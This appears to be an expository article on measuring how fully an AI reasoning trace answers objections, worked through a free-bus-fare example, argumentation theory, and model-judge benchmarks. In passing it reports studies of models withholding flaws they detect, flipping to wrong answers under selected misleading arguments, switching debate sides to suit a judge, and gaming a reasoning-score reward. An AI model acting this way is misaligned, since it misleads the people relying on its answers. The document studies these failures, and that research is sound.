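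A benefit can outweigh an objection only if the benefit would still exist if the objection were true. A model can grant that few drivers would switch and still point to the gain for poorer riders, because that gain doesn't depend on drivers. But the same gain can't outweigh an objection about service cuts, because the cuts are a reason to doubt that riders would gain at all.

Another commenter at Daily Nous describes a response that is harder to classify, in which someone admits that an objection is serious but argues that it applies equally to every serious alternative. This can answer the objection when a council is choosing between policies. If keeping bus fares would lead to the same cuts as abolishing them, the cuts are no reason to keep fares. This would show only that free buses are no worse in this respect, not that they are a good policy.

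### The straw man and the weak man

A sound reply can still mislead readers about the state of a dispute. The familiar case is the straw man, in which someone distorts an opponent's position and refutes the distortion. A model would do this if it turned the planner's objection into the claim that free buses would bankrupt the city, and then refuted that claim.

*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified another form, which doesn't distort what anyone said. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains that a person can also misrepresent the opposition in general by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. Philosophers now call this the weak man. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) divides it into three steps: pick the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments, defeat it, and draw a larger conclusion about the opponent or the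 whole case. In one example, a supporter of local food cites lower fuel use, less fertiliser and help for local farmers. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous.

The free-bus trace comes close to this, because its one conclusive reply is to the planner's weakest objection. It becomes a weak man only if the model then concludes that its recommendation has withstood criticism. Dismissing a poor objection first can be sensible. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of someone who starts a discussion of gay marriage by dismissing a blogger's worry that it would allow him to marry his box turtle. That is fair as long as nobody treats the blogger as the best the other side has to offer.

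A related trick, the hollow man, invents an opponent, often with a phrase like "some might say." A model that raises objections to its own conclusion has no actual opponent to quote, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of a hollow man. The test is whether a well-informed critic would make the objection.

Weak men are hard to spot. Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that these fallacies work only on people who don't notice the misrepresentation, and that noticing it requires knowing the correct representation. A reader who suspects a straw man can look up what the objector wrote. That check may not expose a weak man, because every sentence about retraining may be true and the reader has to know about service cuts from another source.

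### Attack and defence in Dung's theory

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Phan Minh Dung (1995) set out to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He considered only which arguments attack which, not their content. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs (b, a), each meaning that b attacks a. In these terms, an objection attacks a conclusion, and a reply attacks an objection.

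Three definitions give the theory its content:

- A set of arguments S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. Dung then calls x acceptable with respect to S.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

Take four arguments about the buses:

- a: The city should make its buses free.
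- b: Lost fares would force service cuts.
- c: A national grant would replace the fares.
- d: Only rural districts can apply for the grant.

Here b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Before anyone raises d, the set {a, c} is admissible because its members don't attack each other, c attacks the only attacker of a, and nothing attacks c.

Once d is added, no admissible set contains a. Such a set would have to include c, the only argument that attacks b, and also an argument that attacks d, but no argument does. The admissible sets are now the empty set, {d} and {b, d}, so the objection about service cuts stands.

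Replies to other objections don't defend argument a against objection b. The definition requires a defence against *every* attacker, so argument a would still fail if the model added fifty more objections to free buses and an unanswerable reply to each. A single good reply to b would be enough. If parking revenue could replace the fares, and nobody had an objection to that, argument a would be defensible again even though the point about the grant had failed.

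Admissibility is a low standard that two conflicting arguments can each meet. In one of Dung's examples, one argument is that Richard Nixon was probably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he probably wasn't because he was a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, so each forms an admissible set by itself. A person could defend either view, and the framework provides no reason to prefer one.

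The verdict also depends on who chose the arguments. If someone builds a framework from the free-bus trace alone and counts its half-reply about walkers as an attack, argument a is defensible because b is missing. A weak man can therefore pass Dung's test until someone adds the missing objection. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that AI systems keep a structured record of their reasoning, with places for objections, attacks between arguments and missing evidence. Such a record could make gaps easier to see, but Chang and Chang offer only a specification and leave testing whether it improves decisions to future work.

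In Dung's framework, an attack is either present or absent, so objections can't differ in weight. On the planner's invented figures, a reader who began fully convinced would be 37% confident after accepting objection A and 93% confident after accepting C, yet either objection, if unanswered, removes a from every admissible set. Partial replies raise the same problem. If the grant replaced four-fifths of the lost fares, it might lower the strength of A from 0.7 to 0.2 and its weight from 0.63 to 0.18. That would weaken the objection substantially without refuting it, but in the framework c must either attack b or not.

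One workaround is to include only objections above a certain weight. The framework would then leave out the objection about retraining, but failing to answer the one about service cuts would still defeat the conclusion. The planner would have to choose the threshold herself, and careful raters could disagree about which objections meet it.

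## How strong objections are generated

The planner noticed that the free-bus trace left out service cuts because she already knew about bus finance. Someone who took their objections from the trace would have tested it only on walkers and retraining, and the trace would have done quite well. A test therefore needs objections from outside the trace. They can come from another model, the same model in a fresh conversation, a standard list of questions, or people who have argued about the subject before, though each of these sources will also miss some objections.

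### Asking a model to criticise its own answer

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, raised the possibility that a model can detect flaws that it does not state. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, the critique was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game. People given such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them, although some of the flaws were minor.

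Saunders and colleagues tested whether models stated everything they could detect by comparing two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question. In the first, the model only estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate won. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how valid and serious the critiques were, and the answer with the less serious critique won. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

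On summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap stayed roughly constant from the smallest model to the largest. The gap was similar on a logic task, but the critiques worked better on addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues mention a less interesting explanation for the gap on summaries. A model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed without knowing of any particular flaw.

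Later work has shown more directly that models can correct errors they usually leave uncorrected. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often fail to correct an error in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this "blind spot" across fourteen open models. The rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average rate by 89.3%. If one word is enough to prompt the correction, the model already had the knowledge to make it.

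A tester can use this by presenting the answer as somebody else's work. But these experiments mostly concern mistakes in worked solutions, and the free-bus trace contains no false sentence about the timetable for a critic to catch. Stating a criticism may also be a separate skill from noticing that one is needed, and the training method in *Critique-RL* (2025) has a stage for each. None of this later work repeats the 2022 comparison on contested questions, so it doesn't show how many objections to a policy a current model could state but leaves out.

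### Prompting a critic for the best case against

The tester can instead give a critic the recommendation and ask for the strongest case against it. A critic who also sees the whole trace can check its premises, but may focus on whatever the trace discusses. A critic who sees only the conclusion, "the city should make its buses free", has to think about what free buses would do, which makes an objection such as service cuts easier to find. Trying both seems sensible.

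*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends that the critic first restate the argument in its strongest fair form, a practice called steelmanning, so that it doesn't focus on typos and clumsy phrasing. The tutorial also warns against the "iron man", a version stronger than the author's actual position. For example, a critic that steelmans the free-bus plan might add a national grant to replace the fares, without saying so, and then conclude that service cuts are not a problem. To prevent this, the tutorial recommends that the critic list any repairs separately.

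The critic may also agree with the conclusion it has to attack. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tested four models on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, excluding any on which a model changed its view when the question was reworded. The models won more debates when they defended the view they already held. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing which view the model held, it generally rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

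So a critic that disagrees with the position it is assigned can still write good objections, at least by another model's standards. Its lower win rate may reflect the judge's views more than the quality of its objections. In the debates where both sides wrote at once, the judge, also a model, picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior views mattered a good deal. If the judge and the debaters had similar views, each debater would have won more often when it argued for what it believed. When the debaters could choose which position to defend and knew that the judge disagreed with them, they also often switched sides. The tester should therefore assign the critic to argue against the conclusion and leave the council's opinions out of the prompt.

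Asking a model for "the best case against" a conclusion can still produce a stock list. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models comment on photographs that people have posted for advice. When one person explicitly set aside a focus problem and asked about composition, the smaller models still began with focus, then worked through a standard set of topics. When another person wondered whether a blur was a mistake, small models praised it as an artistic choice. The strongest models did better but still covered most of the standard topics regardless of the question. Photography is very different from transport policy, but a stock list of objections to a transport policy might similarly cover cost, fairness, public acceptance and staff training, and Objection C would fit on it.

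### Attacking a key premise

Breaking the argument into parts makes it harder for the critic to fall back on a list. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting the main conclusion and the premise, attacking each separately, and combining the results into a counterargument. The free-bus trace has premises about riders' welfare and about drivers leaving their cars, so attacking the premise about drivers soon leads to objection B.

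These steps lead to A only if the critic also writes down what the argument takes for granted. Free travel makes riders better off only if the buses keep running about as often as they do now, an assumption that appears nowhere in the trace. ArgBench, a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, includes several in which a model has to supply a "warrant", the unstated link between a premise and a conclusion. Supplying warrants may be the most useful skill in the collection for generating strong objections, because an author who has overlooked an assumption is unlikely to have defended it.

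The critic then has to choose what to attack. Earlier systems, reviewed in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2025), looked for "attackable" sentences or weak premises. It is better to start with the most central premise, because the weakest one may be peripheral, like the estimate of retraining time.

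Published scores don't show how well models generate strong objections. Ajjour and colleagues score generated arguments by how close they are in meaning to arguments that people wrote, so a decisive new objection could score lower than a paraphrase of a weak existing one. They acknowledge that such automatic measures have limitations. A small DeepSeek-R1 model scored 0.789 on the generation tasks and 0.814 when told to think step by step.

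### Argument schemes and critical questions

Philosophers of argument have catalogued common patterns of reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and listed "critical questions" to ask before accepting an argument of each kind. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates this with arguments about sunscreen. One is an argument from analogy, in which a speaker says a friend doesn't need sunscreen today because the speaker went without it yesterday and came to no harm. The critical questions include whether the weather will be similar and whether the two people have similar skin. If the argument is that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr Smith says so, the questions are whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and what Dr Smith actually said.

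The method has four steps:

1. Identify the scheme behind each part of the argument.
2. Fill in the standard questions for that scheme.
3. Find out the answers.
4. Turn any damaging answer into an objection.

A list of questions can point the critic towards something the trace never mentions. In the free-bus case, the comparison with another town is an argument from analogy, and asking what else was different there would lead to the new tram line. The claim that free travel would benefit riders is an argument from consequences. Asking what other consequences free travel would have leads to the lost fares, and then to the timetable.

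Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a benchmark from 220 passages of real debate and online discussion. They used templates based on the schemes, together with an open model, Llama-3-70B, to produce nearly 5,000 questions, and journalists and fact-checkers labelled each one. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if that was unlikely, and invalid if, for example, it was unrelated to the text or would fit any text. About 61% were useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

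Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 then wrote three questions each for 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score, with just under 57% of its questions judged useful, and the worst model scored 42%. These scores are probably a little low because the scoring method counted questions that matched nothing in the reference set as failures. Some questions were formulaic. Half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker gives for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on a similar template but was better at choosing which claim to put in it.

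The labels could exclude questions that reveal omissions, because the guidelines treat a question as invalid if it introduces a concept that the passage doesn't contain. That rule keeps out irrelevant questions, but an annotator who applied it strictly to the free-bus trace could reject "what would happen to the timetable?" A tester also can't simply have a model sort the questions. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had models apply the three labels directly, agreement with the human labels never rose above 0.1.

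A useful question also needs an answer before it can become an objection, because the answer may favour the argument. Yeginbergen and colleagues search for these answers. For each argument, their system writes five questions that challenge its main points, sends them to a web search engine, and gives the results to a model, which writes a counterargument of at most three sentences. The search results improved the counterarguments, especially in relevance, persuasiveness and factual accuracy. For the buses, a search could find what share of the budget comes from fares, which strongly affects the strength of objection A.

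### Drawing on human debates

A tester can collect objections from people who have already argued about a question. Yeginbergen and colleagues took their test material from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used a model to shorten the exchanges, checked the summaries by hand and produced 150 pairs of arguments and counterarguments, each three sentences long. The original counterarguments averaged 30 sentences, so the summaries must have left out a good deal of detail. The researchers also excluded philosophical and very subjective topics, on which models tended to give bland, safe replies. Those are among the topics where a reader might most want to know whether a model has answered the best objection.

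Human debates may also miss the strongest objections, because people raise whatever occurs to them or annoys them. There may be no debate at all about a new proposal in a particular city. Human debates are still the best available check on whether models generate the objections that people raise.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 195 debates from *The New York Times*, in which 1,039 invited writers answered questions in short essays, and asked five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged how far any two arguments in a debate overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other in its group was substantially the same. To compare groups of different sizes, they calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of up to five.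 For instance, if two of nine writers make the same argument, each counts as half unique, because a sample of five that includes one of them has an even chance of including the other.

On this measure, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' when one typical argument was taken from each model. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up essential hygiene while giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same, but others wrote about hand-washing, advertising, religious ritual and cultural differences in hygiene standards. The pattern also held in 61 longer debates from *Boston Review*, where 78.6% of the human arguments and 18.4% of the models' were unique.

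The models did better when Kim and colleagues asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model then recovered about half of the distinct human arguments. Much of the added variety came from other arguments, since between 40% and 52% of the models' arguments matched nothing a human writer had said in the same debate. Some of these look reasonable. For example, three models argued that restaurants should take salt shakers off the table for the sake of public health, and none of the six human writers did. But no model suggested raising entrance fees to relieve overcrowding in national parks, although one of the four human writers did.

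Kim and colleagues measured main arguments, not objections. In a yes-or-no debate, the main argument on one side is usually an objection to the other, but a model given a particular conclusion to attack might search differently from one writing an essay. The study also didn't measure quality, so it can't show that the arguments the models missed were strong. It does suggest that the objections one model writes in one attempt will probably be narrow in range, and that a trace could answer all of them and still leave unanswered some that an informed person would raise. The missing objections are likely to be specific, because the models' supporting reasons tended to be general and hedged, while people more often named a particular case or measure. Objection A depends on particulars like how much of this bus company's income comes from fares.

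The essays also show where models place their replies to objections. Kim and colleagues had a model label each paragraph by its role, counting it as a rebuttal if it mainly answered an opposing position. The table gives the chance that a rebuttal paragraph is followed by another rebuttal or by a proposal.

| After a rebuttal paragraph comes | *New York Times*, people | *New York Times*, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
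|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another rebuttal paragraph | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| A proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |

In the short essays, the models moved on to a proposal twice as often as people did. They also spent less time on opposing views, which may be partly because of the limit of about 350 words. In the long essays, they stayed with rebuttal longer than people did. In both collections, the sequence of thesis, one paragraph of support and then rebuttal was about three times as common in the models' essays as in the human ones. The labels don't record which objection a paragraph answers or whether the answer is good.

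### Pooling several models and selecting

A single model misses half of the human arguments, but pooling the varied essays from all five models raised the share recovered to 73.9%. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments that more than one person had made, but only 67.8% of those made by a single person. If the same is true of objections, a pool of models will nearly always include the familiar ones but miss about a third of those that only one informed critic, perhaps the planner, would raise.

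A pool also contains far more objections than a tester can use, so the tester has to choose among them. One possible rule is to keep those that most often make a model change its answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) shows what this rule selects.

The experiment has two stages. In the first, a model argues for an assigned wrong option on a multiple-choice question, in one, three, five or ten sentences. In the second, a model answers the question normally in a fresh conversation. If its answer is right, it reads the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and answers again. The flip rate here counts only switches away from a right answer. Nobody tells the model that it is wrong or asks whether it is sure, so the experiment mostly separates the effect of the argument from social pressure.

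Nikeghbal and colleagues used 2,052 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and seven models with their reasoning modes switched off. Flip rates for anonymous arguments ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Longer arguments made little difference on average. Telling a model that it had written the same argument itself in an earlier session raised the flip rate by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Across the models, the flip rate was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, and a question about free buses is probably closer to moral disputes. Models that reason before they answer might flip less often, but this experiment didn't test them.

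The researchers then pooled the ten-sentence arguments from all seven models and, for each question, kept the one that had flipped the most models. The resulting set, called MaxFlip, raised every model's flip rate, and the average rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. The largest increase was 23.6 points, for Qwen3.5-9B, while GPT-5.1's increase of 2.4 points was within the margin of error. Some of the gain probably comes from the selection itself, because the researchers tested the arguments on the same seven models they had used to choose them. GPT-5.1, one of the hardest models to flip, wrote nearly a quarter of the selected arguments.

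Every argument in MaxFlip defends a wrong answer, so none can soundly refute the right one, and the selection rule picked the arguments that best misled models. That is useful for testing whether a model gives way too easily. It isn't a reliable way to find the strongest objections to a conclusion, because it selects arguments for their effect on models rather than their merit. A flip rate also doesn't distinguish a model that rightly resists a MaxFlip argument from one that wrongly resists objection A without answering it.

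Testers who select objections by how well they persuade model judges may also end up favoring long lists of arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models argue legal cases before twenty judge models. With fifteen of the judges, the advocate that made more arguments won more often. The effect was small, and statistically significant for twelve of the twenty judges.

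The alternative is to have raters judge the weight of each objection before anyone sees what it does to a model's answer. If the raters are models, they may discard the objections that pooling was meant to find. Kim and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators on essays from the same debates. All six favoured essays whose main argument someone else had also made over essays with a unique one, though for one evaluator the preference among human essays was not statistically significant. Agreement between models is also limited reassurance. In Stan and Napoletano's *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), panels of three fairly small models deliberated on questions with known answers, and unanimous panels were wrong 18% of the time. If every model in the pool rates an unusual objection as weak, the tester would do well to show it to someone who knows the subject before dropping it.

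## Measuring how completely a text answers objections

Once a tester has a list of objections and a rule for what counts as an answer, they can score a text by its rebuttal coverage, which is the share of those objections that the text answers. The procedure below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established standard. Researchers have built several instruments that carry out parts of this procedure, but each one described here leaves out at least one step.

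### From a list of objections to a score

The measurement has five steps:

1. Fix the list of objections.
2. Give each objection a weight (strength times centrality).
3. Find the passage, if there is one, that replies to each objection.
4. Grade each reply from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the grades.

The list of objections has to come from outside the trace, and the tester should weight them before reading the replies. Otherwise the tester may count a good reply twice, once by giving it a high grade and again by deciding that the objection was never very strong.

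Finding the reply takes care because it may be far from the objection. It may also appear only in the reasoning trace, which doesn't help a reader who sees only the answer, so the tester should score the trace and the answer separately.

One way to grade a reply is by the fraction of the objection's strength it removes. The grant that replaced four-fifths of the lost fares lowered the strength of objection A from 0.7 to 0.2, so a reply citing it would earn 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. A reply that doesn't count as an answer earns 0.

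If w is the weight of an objection and g is the grade of the reply to it, there are three simple ways to combine the grades:

- Plain average: the sum of the g values, divided by the number of objections.
- Weighted average: the sum of the w × g values, divided by the sum of the w values.
- Score on the strongest objection: the value of g for the objection with the largest w.

Suppose that a colleague of the planner weighs the three objections to free buses without seeing her figures, and then grades the trace.

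| Objection | Weight | Grade of the reply | Weight × grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lost fares would force service cuts | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B: new riders would be walkers, not drivers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C: staff would need retraining | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

The plain average is 1.5 / 3, or 50%. The weighted average is 0.35 / 1.4, or 25%. The score on the strongest objection is 0. The planner's weights of 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07 would give a weighted average of 22%, so the disagreement between the two raters has little effect on this result.

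### When each summary misleads

The plain average is easy to inflate. Suppose the model raises seven more objections as trivial as C and answers them all perfectly. If the tester adds them to the list, the plain average rises from 50% to 85%, and the weighted average rises from 25% to 50% because the small weights add up. Only the score on the strongest objection stays the same, at 0. This is another reason to finalize the list before reading the trace.

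Duplicates have the opposite effect. If the list includes objection A three times in different words, the weighted average falls to 12%, although the trace is no worse. Pooling objections from several models will produce many near-duplicates, so the tester has to merge them first.

Even with a clean list, the weighted average lets good replies to lesser objections make up for silence on the main one. A text that fully answers B and C but ignores A, the objection most likely to defeat the policy, scores 43%. That is only modestly below the 57% for a text that fully answers A but ignores B and C. The average measures how thorough the replies are, and a bad policy can be defended thoroughly, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that a reader should be 25% confident in free buses.

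The score on the strongest objection depends on how the objections are ranked. If two objections have weights of 0.50 and 0.45 and the text answers only one of them, the score is 1 or 0 depending on which rater set the weights. In such cases the tester could use the lowest grade among the objections that are too close to rank. The score also leaves out every objection except the strongest. A text that answered A perfectly and ignored B would score 1, even though B alone could remove half the recommendation's support.

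It is therefore better to publish the table of weights and grades along with all three summaries than to pick one number.

### Global sufficiency

Researchers who grade written arguments have mostly given each text a single score. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of what makes an argument good and organized them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, grouped by logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Three experts scored 320 arguments on every dimension. One of the dialectical dimensions is global sufficiency, which in its strict form requires the author to counter all objections.

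As with Johnson's dialectical tier, the number of possible objections may be infinite. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite T. Edward Damer's more relaxed standard, under which authors have to rebut only the counterarguments they can anticipate. For debates, they cite Daniel Cohen, who asks whether participants have sufficiently answered all questions and objections.

An argument can do well on other dimensions but lack global sufficiency. One of their examples is the argument that everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and that execution violates it. The argument is clear and its logic seems sound, but it doesn't answer the objection that murderers forfeit this right.

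Damer's standard is close to what a council needs from a model, but a single score for it doesn't record how the rater did each of the five steps, which include thinking of the objections, weighing them and grading the replies. If two raters disagree about the free-bus trace, nobody can tell whether one judged the reply about walkers more harshly or thought of an objection the other missed, such as service cuts.

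### Minimal Dialectical Quality

Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, tried to make the judgement less subjective by using only what is in the text. A text has Minimal Dialectical Quality if it supports its main points with cogent arguments and rebuts counterarguments effectively "when these are present". Their system estimates the probability that an essay meets this standard and labels the essay good or bad according to a threshold of 50% or 70%. It has three modules:

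- An argument-mining module finds the claims and premises in the text and works out which of them support or attack which others.
- A quality module grades individual arguments, such as how strong an attack is.
- A reasoning module applies a probabilistic relative of Dung's theory to the resulting graph and calculates whether the main claims survive.

To get reference scores, Rocha and colleagues used 402 student essays that other researchers had already graded. They converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. Let C be the cogency of the main claim, adjusted for the quality of its supporting claims, K the strength of the counterargument, and R the strength of the rebuttal. The score is then:

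- C, if the essay contains no counterargument to the main claim;
- C − K + R, if the counterargument is stronger than the rebuttal (with negative results set to 0);
- (C + K + R) / 3, if the rebuttal is at least as strong as the counterargument.

In the worked example, C is 93, K is 80 and R is 40, so the essay scores 53. It passes at the 50% threshold and fails at 70%.

The same essay would have scored 93 if the student had deleted the counterargument. Making the rebuttal as strong as the counterargument, at 80, would have raised the score to only (93 + 80 + 80) / 3, or 84. Under these formulas, including an objection raises the score only if the average of K and R is higher than C. The free-bus trace loses no points for leaving out service cuts.

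This follows from the definition, as Rocha and colleagues acknowledge. They present the measure as a minimum standard that other standards have to supplement, and they deliberately exclude outside knowledge. The measure can detect when a model raises A and then fails to answer it, but not when the model never raises A.

The system also mishandles objections that an essay does include. One student argued that governments should decide punishments case by case. The student mentioned that fixed punishments would save judges' time and narrow the gap between rich and poor, but answered neither objection. The mining module labelled both as support, and the essay passed. Another essay called for censorship of violent media. The system failed it because of a successful attack on one claim, though the human graders had thought the flaw minor. The software made no error in that case, but its graph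 could not represent how little the point mattered.

The researchers also compared the measure with human judgement on 172 essays written by ChatGPT, which two annotators had graded. The system's good and bad labels reached a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that counts both labels equally) of 81 out of 100, compared with 72 for DeepSeek-R1 and 62 for GPT-4. On the numerical scores, agreement was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because two versions had done about equally well on the student essays and the researchers kept the one that did better on the ChatGPT essays. The other version scored 65 there. More importantly, the annotators' scores covered contradiction, repetition and irrelevant content, so agreement with them isn't evidence that the system can tell a good rebuttal from a bad one.

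### Replies to peer reviewers

In peer review, the objections to a scientific paper come from reviewers rather than from its authors. The authors reply point by point, so a grader can check the replies against the reviewers' list and see which objections went unanswered.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Rebuttal*, had a model grade such replies on nine components, each from 0 to 5:

| Dimension | Components |
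|---|---|
| Relevance | Coverage of all major points; answering the question asked; specificity |
| Argumentation | Logical consistency; supporting evidence; engagement with the underlying concern |
| Communication | Professional tone; clarity; constructiveness |

The final score is a plain average, so tone counts as much as coverage. A reply whose coverage falls from 5 to 2 loses only a third of a point overall. The rubric doesn't weight objections, except by referring to major points. A tester adapting the rubric to free buses would do better to record separate relevance and argumentation scores for each objection.

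Ma and colleagues used the rubric to test a system that splits a review into separate concerns, gathers evidence on each and plans the replies before drafting them. With GPT-5-mini, the system raised coverage from 3.61 to 4.34 and specificity from 2.96 to 4.29. The model was the same in both cases, so the gain came from making it track the objections and plan its answers.

To validate the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, nine researchers graded replies to 33 review comments on their own recent papers without knowing which system had written each reply. Their scores and the judge's had a Kendall correlation of 0.646, which means the two usually put replies in the same order. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5-mini left the comparison between systems almost unchanged.

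The absolute scores agreed much less closely. The researchers gave Gemini's direct replies 2.79 for responsiveness and coverage on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint. The judge gave the same replies 4.13 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 5. The two categories aren't identical, but the gap between the scores is large. Using the multi-step system raised the human score by 1.42 points and the judge's by only 0.37. This judge could help show which of two traces answers objections better, but it would be risky to take a score of 4 out of 5 from it as a sign that a trace had answered most of them.

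*Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) graded at a finer level. It divided 13 reviews of four papers into 185 segments and matched them to the replies the papers' authors had written. A judge model then assessed whether a generated reply refuted the reviewer where the authors had done so. On this measure, called strength of refutation, an older Gemini model scored 0.12 when it replied to a whole review at once and 0.29 when it replied segment by segment. It scored 0.76 when given correct labels for whether the reviewer was mistaken, the kind of mistake and the kind of reply to give.

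That last increase partly reflects how well the model followed instructions, because the labels included instructions such as rejecting the criticism. When the model had to predict the labels itself, it scored 0.29 again.

Agreeing with the authors also raises the score for strength of refutation, but the authors have an interest in defending their paper and may have disputed a point they should have conceded. Khatri and Patwardhan acknowledge that the model judge may be biased or miss scientific nuances. Six researchers who tried the tool gave it an average of 3.92 out of 5 for refuting mistaken criticism appropriately, but their ratings don't test the judge. A question like free buses would usually have no authors' reply to use as a reference.

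### A Toulmin-based score for reasoning traces

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE: Toulmin-based Reasoning Assessment through Constructive Elements*, propose a score for chains of thought. The score draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument and the psychologist John Flavell's account of how people monitor their own thinking. It is unrelated to Chang and Chang's specification for keeping records of reasoning, which is also called TRACE.

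A small model gives each sentence one or more of eight labels, or none. The labels are claim, evidence, warrant, backing, qualifier, "rebuttal", monitoring and evaluation. In Toulmin's vocabulary, a "rebuttal" is a counterargument or exception, so this label marks sentences that raise objections. Kim and Yang then calculate two quantities:

- State validity is the average, over all sentences, of how closely a sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, from 0 to 1.
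- Transition coherence is ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1), where the three terms count good, bad and all transitions from one labelled sentence to the next.

The final score is 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence.

The approved combinations include a claim alone or a warrant with backing, but none includes an objection, so a sentence that only raises an objection gets 0 for state validity. If one sentence in four does this, state validity can't exceed 0.75. Moving from an objection to a claim counts as a good transition, on the assumption that the claim resolves the objection. The score would therefore give the same credit to "lost fares would force service cuts; a national grant would replace them" and "lost fares would force service cuts; free buses would be popular" if the labels were the same. A trace that states two objections in a row before answering both is also counted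 as having a bad transition.

Kim and Yang validated the score on 26,320 reasoning samples from seven models across 39 benchmarks. Average scores correlated at 0.741 with the share of answers that were correct, a much stronger correlation than for the trace's length or vocabulary. They chose which transitions to count as good or bad by trying the possible sets and keeping the one with the highest correlation, so some of that figure reflects the selection. The benchmarks also all have known answers. The difference in score between correct and incorrect answers was smallest in business, economics and law, the fields closest to a decision about bus fares, where it averaged 0.038.

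Researchers labelled 400 sentences, and the small model found only 55% of those that raised an objection. Kim and Yang also describe traces that score well for fluent reasoning despite starting from a false premise, and others that score badly for hesitancy despite reaching the right answer.

The most revealing failures occurred when the score was used as a reward for training a small model. With no other reward, the model's traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. Adding a reward for length made the traces longer again, but their well-structured reasoning had no bearing on the facts. Only adding a reward for correct answers reduced the problem, and this can't be done when nobody knows the correct answer.

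### How model judges go wrong

Models do most of the grading in this research, and one of their characteristic mistakes is to reward length. Kim and Yang cite several surveys that found that model judges favor longer answers. When Ma and colleagues removed the part of their system that checks the plan for each reply, coverage rose from 4.51 to 4.54 while constructiveness fell from 4.09 to 4.05, a result they call a coverage paradox. A long reply touches on more points, and the judge apparently counted some of them as answered. Differences that small could be noise, but the replies they read supported this explanation. Asked to clarify two terms, the system without the check produced a generic glossary, while the full system proposed specific changes to the paper.

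The check made the replies more useful but did not correct the judge's preference. A more direct remedy would be to have the judge pick out the passage that answers each objection before grading it. When Khatri and Patwardhan graded replies to whole reviews, they similarly matched each segment of the review to the relevant part of the reply, but they did not measure whether this made the judge more accurate.

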